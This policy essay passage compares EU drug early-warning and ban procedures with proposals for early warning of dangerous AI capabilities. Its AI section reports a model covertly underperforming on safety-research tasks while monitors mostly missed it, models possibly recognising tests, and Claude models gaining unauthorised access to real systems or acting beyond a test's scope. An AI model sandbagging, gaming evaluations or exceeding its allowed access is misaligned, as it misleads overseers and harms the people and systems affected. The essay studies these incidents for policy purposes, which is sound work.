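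The average time to control is also biased downward for recent drugs. A drug first found in 2024 can count as a completed case in 2026 only if governments controlled it within two years, so the average for that year's drugs will look too short until the slower cases are completed. A better statistic would include all notified drugs and report the share under control after one, two and five years. It would also separate drugs that nobody has found for years from those still on sale.

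### Is faster always better?

Legal control can come too late to cover any of the period when a drug does the most harm. The stimulant 5-IT emerged in Sweden in the first half of 2012 and played a part in at least 15 deaths, according to the STRIDA researchers. A control procedure that takes more than two years does little to protect the first users of such a drug, even if it prevents the drug from returning later.

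The main argument against controlling new substances quickly is that substitutes replace them. JWH-018 was one of the first synthetic cannabinoids identified in the smoking mixtures known as Spice. After several countries banned it, at least eight similar substances reached the German market within about three years of the first finds (*“Spice”-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany*). Germany and other countries then turned to banning whole groups of substances.

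An extreme example shows how faster bans could backfire. Suppose sellers introduce a replacement on the day each ban takes effect, and each new drug circulates for 194 days before the network is notified, as cychlorphine did. If every ban takes 845 days, the market will go through about four drugs in ten years, and the network will be unaware of the current one 23% of the time. If bans take only 200 days, there will be about 18 drugs, and the network will be unaware of the current one 97% of the time, so doctors and laboratories will almost always be dealing with a drug they haven't been warned about.

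Real sellers are slower than this, and some may give up if bans arrive before they have recovered their costs. The example also leaves out the main benefit of a ban, a smaller supply. But it does show that faster bans are much safer when notification becomes faster too. A quick succession of drugs could exhaust a small laboratory's budget for reference standards.

In 2011, the EMCDDA was already cautious about treating speed as the goal. Its then director, Wolfgang Götz, wrote that responses should protect public health "with the minimum adverse consequences" and described drug law as one of several options. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't excuse every delay. Waiting before a risk assessment can produce better evidence about whether a drug is dangerous, but waiting afterwards produces little because the experts have already reported. The time the Commission spends preparing a directive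 is therefore the easiest to cut. The two months for Parliament and the Council are easier to justify, since they give elected politicians a chance to stop a criminal law.

Sweden's two-stage approach partly avoids the trade-off between speed and care. Sweden restricted cychlorphine within four months of the seizure and moved it to the narcotics list five months later. The EU procedure has no such first stage.

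Even so, quick control did not keep cychlorphine out of Sweden. The country recorded five deaths with confirmed exposure to the drug. At most one could have occurred in August 2024, so at least four occurred in or after August 2025, when cychlorphine was already a controlled narcotic there. Estonia, with about an eighth of Sweden's population, had 24 deaths and did not control the drug until February 2026. Faster control may explain some of that difference, but Estonia already had a much more serious problem with potent synthetic opioids, so we can't tell from the two totals how many lives the Swedish law saved.

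## Should early warning serve bans or public health alerts?

Sweden's quick action against cychlorphine did not prevent deaths there. A ban acts on sellers, but while it is still being drafted, a warning can reach the people who take the drug. The same laboratory result can support both, but it has to meet different requirements for each.

A ban can send people to prison and is hard to reverse, so it needs evidence that can survive a challenge. Collecting that evidence takes months, and some of it may have to stay confidential, for example while police investigate a seller. The 2023 regulation on the EUDA (Council of the EU, 2023) requires the agency to respect any conditions attached to the information it receives. An alert has to be quick, and plain enough for a hostel worker or a user's friend to follow. The issuer can withdraw a mistaken alert the next day, though people who have seen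 several false alarms may ignore later ones.

### The EUDA's newer services

Under the European Drug Alert System, the focal points report serious risks from any drug to the EUDA. The EUDA checks each report against other sources, including the Early Warning System, the World Health Organization and civil society groups, and then sends a "risk communication" to the relevant national authorities. The agency can suggest responses, but governments don't have to follow them. The focal points must later tell the agency what their countries did.

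The agency officially launched the system on 18 November 2025, more than sixteen months after the regulation began to apply. Eight days later it launched the threat assessment system, which studies a problem in more depth. According to the EUDA's *New threat assessment system launched to strengthen Europe’s response to drug-related threats* (2025), a single member state can ask for a threat assessment through its focal point or its member of the agency's Management Board. Member states can request an initial report only if a majority of them agree.

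The EUDA's account of its work in 2025 shows how much each service produced:

| Service | Trigger | Recipients | Output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Warning System messages | A new drug, or signs that one is causing harm | Focal points and Europol | 50 formal notifications; six alerts and advisories |
| European Drug Alert System | A serious drug-related risk of European relevance | National authorities | Three risk communications |
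| Threat assessment system | Signals from monitoring, or a request from the Commission or one member state | The Commission and, as appropriate, member states | One pilot report |
| Initial reports | Concern at the EUDA, the Commission or a majority of member states | The Commission and member states | Three reports |

None of the three risk communications was about a new psychoactive substance. One warned of illicit North American cannabis that might contain pesticides. According to the EUDA, authorities intercepted about 21 tonnes of herbal cannabis in each of the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp that year, most of it Canadian. Another described signs that fentanyl was becoming more available and doing more harm in Bulgaria. The third concerned an outbreak of hepatitis A in several countries that affected people who use drugs, among others. A new ban would have achieved nothing in any of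 these cases, because cannabis and fentanyl are already illegal and hepatitis A is a viral infection. These cases are a good argument for an alert system that doesn't depend on a drug's legal status.

The EUDA's pilot threat assessment, published in June 2025, examined nitazenes and carfentanil in the Baltic states. Its *Threat assessment report* has an annex on treating opioid poisoning before and after patients reach hospital, which doctors could use without waiting for a change in the law. But the report came late, since nitazenes were already common in Estonian drug deaths in 2023.

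A wider study, the EUDA's *Assessment of the threat posed by highly potent synthetic opioids in Europe*, looks two years ahead. It sets out two scenarios, without predicting which will happen, and lists priority actions. This could help a government decide, for instance, how much naloxone to buy before it knows which opioid will come next.

Neither service has to warn the people who take the drugs, so in practice the public depends on national health agencies and independent groups.

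### From the first sample to a public warning

One such group is TEDI, a European network of drug-checking services. TEDI's *MDMA Adulteration Warning* (2026) concerns PMMA, which is more dangerous than MDMA and has been banned in the EU since 2002. In late July 2026, drug-checking services began to find PMMA in pills sold as ecstasy. By 1 October, services in Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland had found it in pills with seven logos, and TEDI published the warning that day.

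The interval was about nine weeks. Writing the warning can't have taken long, because it included data up to the day of publication. Recognising that finds in different countries formed a pattern probably took longer. The services may also have warned their own visitors much earlier.

The warning advises anyone who thinks a pill is weak not to take another, because PMMA can take three hours to reach its full effect. It adds that home test kits may miss PMMA if the pill also contains MDMA. It lists the signs of poisoning, gives the emergency numbers and explains how to cool a person down. It also includes the caveat that the list of pills is incomplete and that pills with the same logo can have different contents. Without that caveat, people could conclude that every unlisted pill was safe.

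Local councils can take weeks to pass on a national drug alert. Public Health Scotland issued an alert through RADAR, Scotland's drug alert service, on 12 August 2025 because nitazenes were turning up more often in hospital and post-mortem tests, according to its *RADAR alert issued on nitazenes and contamination of the drugs supply* (2025). Midlothian Council passed the warning on to residents in *Drug alert issued* (2025), dated 23 September, 42 days later. The national alert drew on a quarterly report, so there is no single first sample from which to measure how long the alert itself took.

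At the average rate for 2025, about 28 people in Scotland died in those 42 days after taking nitazenes. Few of them can have lived in Midlothian, which is a small area, and drug workers there had probably seen the alert long before the council's notice. Drink and Drugs News' *PHS issues new nitazenes alert* says the alert was aimed at people working or volunteering in drug services, emergency services, health care, hostels and prisons. Somebody who used drugs alone and had no contact with these services might have learned of the alert only from a notice like the council's, or never heard of it.

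### Who wants what from the data

Enforcement officials value early warning because it helps them keep drugs off the market. In an EUDA press release (2026), Magnus Brunner, the EU's home affairs commissioner, credited the Early Warning System with spotting new trends early. He called for every effort to keep dangerous new products off the market and for the full force of the law to deprive traffickers of their business model.

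Public health officials put more weight on services. A warning to carry naloxone, for example, is of little use where nobody supplies it. Alexis Goosdeel, then the EUDA's director, wanted Europe to use its monitoring and alert systems "to build our response capacity" and to expand prevention, treatment and harm reduction. In a commentary on nitazenes, Giraudon, Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who work at the agency, also asked for lasting funding for these services.

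Harm reduction groups want information to go directly to the people at risk, as TEDI's did. Some also doubt that governments act on warnings. TalkingDrugs' *Nitazenes in the Baltics are a warning for Europe* reports that 96% of Europe's nitazene seizures in 2023 were in the Baltic region, but it calls Estonia's response "somewhat subdued" and describes Latvia and Lithuania as even less well equipped. The EU ban on isotonitazene had by then been in force for years, so a lack of law does not explain the Baltic states' problem.

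Forensic scientists need to share their findings because other laboratories can't easily look for a drug they haven't heard of. The American forensic centre that tracked cychlorphine deaths published an open alert in early 2026 to warn people about the drug. UNODC had consulted the alert by 18 February and cites it in its own work. The warning thus reached a UN body whose data help determine which drugs are considered for control.

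Hardly anyone wants to abolish either bans or alerts. The dispute is mainly about which should take priority when staff are short, and who may see the data.

### Do alerts change what people do?

Neither the number of alerts an agency issues nor yearly death totals can show whether anybody acted on the alerts. Scottish deaths involving nitazenes more than tripled in 2025, but the alert came in August and the total doesn't separate deaths before it from deaths after. Even monthly figures would be hard to interpret. Agencies issue alerts when harm is rising, so deaths may keep rising even if an alert helps. Deaths may also fall after an ineffective alert because a bad batch has run out.

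Breaking the process into steps shows where an alert is likely to fail. Suppose that half of the people at risk hear of it, half of those can tell whether their own drug is affected, and 40% of those do something about it. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%, of the people at risk are safer. These numbers are invented, but the share who can tell does vary by drug, because a pill can be recognised by its logo while heroin that contains a nitazene may look like any other heroin. If only one person in ten can tell, the result drops to 2%.

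Advice that applies to everybody avoids this step. If half of the people at risk hear that they should keep naloxone nearby, and 40% of those do so, the advice changes what 20% of the people at risk do. This may be why the Scottish alert concentrated on naloxone and general advice about opioids. The weakness of this approach is that a second person has to give the naloxone.

Researchers could get better evidence from the uneven spread of alerts. If councils publicise the same alert weeks apart, researchers can compare ambulance calls or naloxone requests in areas where the public has been told with those in areas where it has not. This would be more informative than a national total, but staff in every area may already know about the alert, in which case the comparison would measure only the extra effect of telling the public.

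The opposite fear, that alerts advertise strong drugs, applies less to alerts about a hidden contaminant, because they give readers no product to ask for. Press coverage may have advertised mephedrone in 2010, but that was a stimulant anyone could legally order online.

The risk that a warning will attract users is greater with opioids that people seek out for their strength. The heading of the Midlothian notice calls the drugs more potent than heroin, and the notice adds that some are hundreds of times more potent. This could sound like a recommendation to someone who buys the Estonian street drug known as "strong". TEDI's warning is better because it says that PMMA "never reaches the same high as MDMA", which gives even a reckless reader a reason to avoid it. Agencies can test such wording on people who use drugs before they need to issue a warning.

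### Police access, and why states report

Harm reduction workers worry that people will stop handing in samples if the police use the results. Their fear is reasonable because possession is a crime in many countries. A date, a place and a photograph of a tablet might lead officers to a seller even without personal data. Europol also receives countries' information on new substances.

The number of samples alone is not enough to judge how much police use of a drug-checking service's results deters people from handing in samples, because a fall might only mean that fewer people were worried about their drugs. A fair test would compare the change in a service's samples after the police openly used its results with the change at services elsewhere over the same period. Even a small loss could matter if it were concentrated among dealers, who can hand in a sample before hundreds of people have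 taken the drug.

Removing the police from the system would do more damage, though. Health agencies depend largely on material that police and customs officers have found to warn the public about a new opioid, as they did with cychlorphine.

Member states kept reporting dozens of new substances a year during the three and a half years in which the Commission adopted no bans. This mostly contradicts another argument made by defenders of the current design, that governments report because a ban may follow.

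The ban procedure seems to produce fuller answers on the few drugs it covers. For example, every country answered the EUDA's questions about 2-MMC. The two-week legal deadline probably helped, and a similar deadline could apply to questions about an alert. Bans also matter indirectly, because officers have less reason to search for legal drugs.

### Keeping the two uses apart

Britain divides the work between institutions. Public Health Scotland issues alerts, and the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on which drugs to ban. In the EU, a single agency issues alerts and assesses drugs for possible bans. Splitting the agency would duplicate a lot of expertise, and the alert service would have to request data it can now look up.

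Keeping one agency and restricting what it shares would be cheaper. Health services could receive every seizure result immediately, while police received results from patients and drug-checking services only as regional totals, a few weeks later. Investigators would lose some leads, but a drug-checking service could promise its visitors that no sample could be traced to them, which it can't do convincingly if police see each case.

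Confidentiality needs a time limit too. Members of the Early Warning System need the EUDA's permission to publish its messages, but this rule could be reversed for serious dangers. A health agency could then publish a drug's name, appearance and effects after three days unless the police objected in writing, with reasons, and the objection could lapse after a week. Investigators could still keep the location and the suspects secret. Publication would alert sellers that laboratories had recognised their product, but it would also alert their customers.

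Deadlines may matter more than any of this. The regulation sets time limits for initial reports and risk assessments, but requires only that risk communication be "rapid". When staff are busy, they are likely to put work with a legal deadline first. In 2025 the agency achieved 93% of its top-priority results and 67% of those in the lowest tier, and it attributed some of the shortfall to limited capacity. A deadline of, say, five days for deciding whether to issue an alert would protect alerts from delay in the way existing deadlines protect work on bans.

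Finally, alerts can reach countries where EU law doesn't apply. The regulation lets the agency admit non-EU countries to the European Drug Alert System if they share information in return and protect confidential data equally well. Britain, which no longer belongs to the Early Warning System, could join the alert system without accepting any EU ban.

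## Could the same design give early warning of dangerous AI capabilities?

In drug policy, detecting a danger, warning people and restricting the source are separate jobs, and developers and governments now face all three with advanced AI. A company may discover that a new model (the trained program behind a chatbot or automated assistant) can break into computer networks or help somebody make a weapon. Someone then has to confirm this, tell the people who can defend against it and decide whether to limit access to the model. Institutions exist for each job, but no agency connects them as the EUDA does for new drugs.

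### What governments and developers have set up

The closest legal parallels are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for dangers and report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that also appears in the EU's rules on reporting new drugs.

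A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses an identifiable risk at EU level. This improves on the drug procedure, in which the Scientific Committee assesses a drug only when the Commission asks. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it can request information, test the model and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn. It can also change the compute threshold by delegated act, the instrument it uses to ban drugs. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a threshold change, compared with two for a drug ban.

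The American arrangements are harder to describe because the most important document is secret. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Just Security, the order also created an "AI security clearinghouse", through which companies can cooperate on software flaws, and said that it imposed no mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for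 AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Events in June make that description plausible. The government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to government pressure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the ban on foreigners using Anthropic's model rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, and apparently followed a report that users could get around the model's safeguards. If so, the government gave less public reasoning for that ban than the Commission gave for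 banning 4-BMC.

Developers have also begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, roughly the access its own employees have. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can remove certain narrow categories of information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work with METR and three other assessors. In Apollo Research's assessment, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their own oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests.

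Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of assessors. Assessors on a short visit with a fixed scope can answer a question agreed in advance, but they are less likely to discover a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

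### The cryptography findings as a notification

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards on their models. They had expected to take several years to switch their own systems to newer standards, which don't have these weaknesses, but now plan to do so by the first half of 2027.

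Much of this worked as a drug warning should. Two companies made discoveries independently, and a government knew before the public did. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed the threat. But the companies' statement mentions reporting to only one government. The EUDA formally notifies every member state, whereas other countries had to rely on the US government to pass on the news.

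The public version also contained far less than a drug notification. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or give the dates of discovery. Keeping the methods secret is sensible, because a description could help attackers, whereas a chemist's measurements of a new drug mainly help other chemists. Keeping the dates secret forever is harder to justify, because without them outsiders can't tell whether the government heard within days or months. The companies could publish the dates once most organisations have replaced the vulnerable systems.

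An earlier public sign of what models could do came on 28 July, 130 days before the joint statement, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use, just as a new drug may have harmed nobody when a small amount is first seized. A month later, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)).

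The official warnings were confusing. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, though independent cryptographers said it wasn't practical. Two days later the US National Security Agency called for a faster switch to such standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. A separate official statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged.

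The EUDA's fixed message types could have helped here. Readers can judge urgency without understanding the science if they know that an "alert" needs immediate attention and an "advisory" does not. The July attacks would probably have merited a briefing, and the December weaknesses an advisory with a date for replacing old systems.

### Proposals for reporting capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a more general system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often tell those who can fix it before telling the public. "Finders", such as developers and independent researchers, would report a dangerous capability to a "coordinator" in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can respond. This is meant to give defenders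 as much time as possible before the information becomes public.

In one of their imagined cases, which closely resembles the cryptography findings, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government uses the same ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to a freely available biology tool make it better at designing pathogens. Nobody can take the tool back, so the government tracks its progress and develops countermeasures.

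O'Brien and colleagues also identified four gaps: there were too few reliable tests, people who found dangers had reasons to stay silent, the government was poorly organised to use the reports, and no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by models. At the time, a 2023 executive order required some developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for software flaws but did not restore the duty to report. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order has the right structure but should have been mandatory.

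The James Madison Institute fears that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool. The June action against Anthropic shows that the fear of arbitrary power is reasonable. The institute prefers a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would voluntarily give a government testing centre access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The proposal needs no new law. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the centre early access since 2024.

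A voluntary reporting system would work less well for AI than for drugs, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability may lose sales by reporting it, whereas a police chemist who finds a new opioid has no reason to hide it. A narrow legal duty to report, with published criteria for any restriction, would work better than a secret voluntary framework.

An early warning system for AI would also need a clear definition of what to report. Many experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues considered the existing definitions too vague. Vague rules can lead cautious companies to send the coordinator many trivial reports and let others report nothing. Drug notifications avoid this by requiring a confirmed chemical identity. The AI equivalent could be a short list of facts: the model version, the task, the number of attempts and successes, the help the model received from people, and whether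 its safeguards were on.

### Matching the steps

The steps of the drug system correspond to AI roughly as follows:

| Drug system | AI counterpart | What AI monitoring would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | A model, in each important version | Tests of models that a company uses internally, not only those it sells |
| Reference standard | A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed scoring | Results that different testers can compare |
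| Laboratory | An evaluator | Confirmation by somebody who doesn't profit from the model |
| Formal notification | Disclosure to a coordinator | The same facts for all defenders at the same time |
| Intensive monitoring | Closer testing and faster incident reports | More evidence before a decision on restrictions |
| Listing | A changed threshold | Legal duties for every model that crosses it |

Treating each version of a model as a separate sample matters because danger can arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models also change after release, unlike a molecule of cychlorphine, whose structure chemists need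 to work out only once. OpenAI checked an August update of GPT-5.6 against its own danger thresholds and kept the same safeguards (OpenAI).

Benchmarks are weaker than reference standards. A chemist can identify an unknown powder if it matches a standard in every test. A model that solves a benchmark's hacking tasks can do those tasks, but a model that fails may just have been given poor instructions or too little time, so a benchmark is better at confirming a capability than at ruling one out.

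Anthropic has re-examined stored test records in almost the same way that drug laboratories re-examine stored data. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic and its testing partner had meant the tests to be simulations, but they were connected to the internet by mistake. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some records, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

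The January incident took about seven months to come to light, roughly as long as the 194 days between cychlorphine's seizure and its notification. Preparing for an outside review helped to reveal it, which suggests that evaluators can be useful before they test anything. Agreed rules on keeping such records would make these searches possible at every developer.

AI companies can also impose restrictions short of a ban, an option that EU drug law lacks. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model widely but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Governments could use such partial restrictions when the evidence is too weak for anything stricter.

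### Developers hold the samples

Police can seize a powder without the seller's permission, but an evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer can also decide what the public learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since such information could speed up the development of dangerous models elsewhere, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

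Developers can also write their own thresholds, whereas drug sellers don't decide which substances go on the list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) announced revised thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A company may have learned something that justifies a revision, but an independent body should have to agree before it takes effect.

The EU's power to demand access partly solves the problem of needing permission. This power may matter most for companies that would never volunteer access, provided the Commission has enough skilled staff to use it.

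Models with open weights are the easiest to test and the hardest to restrict. Anyone can download and run them, so any laboratory can test them, but developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones. Early warning can still help, because defenders can repair weaknesses even if nobody can withdraw the model.

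### One ability, many uses

An AI model's ability to find flaws in encryption is harder to restrict on its own than a drug like 2-MMC, which a regulator can control without affecting much else. That ability lets attackers read private messages, but it also lets defenders replace a weak system in time. It probably draws on the same mathematical skill that makes the model useful to scientists.

Withdrawing an AI model that millions of people use for ordinary work would cause far more disruption than mistakenly banning a drug with no known medical use, even if the model is dangerous in some hands. The model's potential harm is also greater, so the balance could favour or oppose a ban. The disruption strengthens the case for narrower measures, such as vetting the users of a particular function, as long as the safeguards keep others out.

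### What a test can miss

A model may perform worse in some situations without disclosing it, whereas a drug can't deliberately evade a mass spectrometer. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

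The experiment showed that the description of a task can change the score considerably, but it did not test for dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't show that Astra would conceal one. An evaluator who had set a threshold of 13% would have reached opposite conclusions from the two versions. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap between versions, so a small gap in one model is poor evidence about the next. Anthropic's risk assessment lists, as one of its limits, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

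The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to give a model the same task under several descriptions and treat a large difference in its results as a warning sign. Evaluators can also train or instruct the model to do its best, and examine its internal activity. None of these methods guarantees an honest result, but a model would have to defeat all of them to avoid detection.

A more ordinary problem is that tests can miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that protect ordinary users were off. At that rate, a test of five runs would have had a 31% chance of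 missing the behaviour. If the behaviour had occurred in one run out of a hundred, a test of 43 runs would have had a 65% chance of missing it. These figures assume that the runs are independent. More runs won't help if a model consistently behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### Harm without a series of cases

Drug agencies learn a lot from poisonings and deaths, which usually happen one at a time. But an AI system that helped someone release a pathogen might cause thousands of deaths within weeks of the first confirmed one. A rule that required ten cases before anyone acted would be useless against that danger.

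The best counterpart in drug policy is the early ban on isotonitazene, which was based largely on the drug's potency and its resemblance to known opioids. AI evaluators cannot infer danger from resemblance as reliably, because models built in similar ways can have different capabilities. They have to rely more on direct tests and on working out in advance which capabilities would matter.

Counting cases is still worthwhile for less extreme harm, such as fraud or break-ins by agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. METR's president told a US Senate hearing in September 2026 that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Small incidents may also warn of larger ones. If developers had to report every time an agent left its test environment, a coordinator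 could see whether this was becoming more common across the industry.

### Why compute is a weak marker

Regulators like to use training compute, just as drafters of drug laws like to use chemical names, because they can write it into a rule and, in principle, check it. But training compute is a poor measure of danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. The reporting duty in the American order of 2023 started at 10²⁶, so it would not have covered those models. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute had typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably check whether a model has passed a compute threshold.

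A fixed threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a given model 845 days later would take only about a sixtieth of the original compute. A threshold not updated in that time would let through models far more capable than the ones it was written for.

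Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that no other measure is available before training starts. Tech Policy Press reasonably treats compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk" and would combine it with capability tests, incident reports and a power to update the criteria. The AI Act partly allows this, because the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.

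### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews show that skilled outsiders can scrutinise a developer's safety claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which is the pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

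Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, so the conclusion would lose its main support once a more capable model arrived. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside, which is good evidence for giving evaluators access to unpublished material.

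METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much deeper access, agreed that the risk from models that existed on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. An early warning threshold is of little use if experts can't tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic could reduce this problem by treating "plausibly crossed" as enough to start closer testing, as the EUDA does when it puts a drug under intensive monitoring long before it has proof of harm.

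Both Anthropic and OpenAI now rely partly on METR. This helps METR compare the two companies, but a gap in its methods could lead both to make the same mistake. Drug monitoring has a similar weakness, since it relies on a few countries to find most new drugs. More evaluators would help, especially if some used different methods.

### How many models fit into 845 days?

The Commission's decision on cychlorphine came 845 days after the Swedish seizure. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, announced Astra on 1 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. That is about one major model every 70 days. At this pace, the company would release twelve in 845 days and almost three in the 194 days before the formal notification of cychlorphine.

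On the day of the Swedish seizure, 14 August 2024, OpenAI's main model was GPT-4o. The company had not yet released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. If an AI rule had started with evidence about GPT-4o that day and taken as long as the cychlorphine ban, it would have arrived in December 2026.

A rule about a capability, such as breaking widely used encryption, would cover every later model that had it, so twelve new models would not necessarily make the rule obsolete. Such a rule is more like a ban on a whole drug family than the listing of a single drug, with the added advantage that a developer can't avoid it by changing the model's design. Until the rule takes effect, though, people can use dangerous models without restriction.

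Defenders need to prepare before a model with a dangerous capability can be freely downloaded. If that happens 180 days after the first model gains the capability, a warning on day 30 leaves 150 days to prepare, but one that takes as long as cychlorphine's notification comes two weeks too late. Even an immediate warning may not give defenders enough time. If Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their cryptography at the end of June 2027, they will have needed 207 days from their joint statement, although they plan to switch critical systems sooner. Hospitals and small companies will probably take longer.

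An early warning system for AI would therefore need time limits where the drug system has none. A developer could have three days to report a dangerous capability, and the coordinator 30 days to decide in writing whether to start closer testing, warn defenders or propose a restriction. If the coordinator proposed a restriction, the government could impose it provisionally for 90 days, after which it would lapse unless evaluators confirmed the danger. Changing a threshold in the AI Act is too slow, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which alone is longer than the gap between two of OpenAI's recent models. The Commission would do better to use its powers over individual models in urgent cases and keep the thresholds for dangers likely to last.
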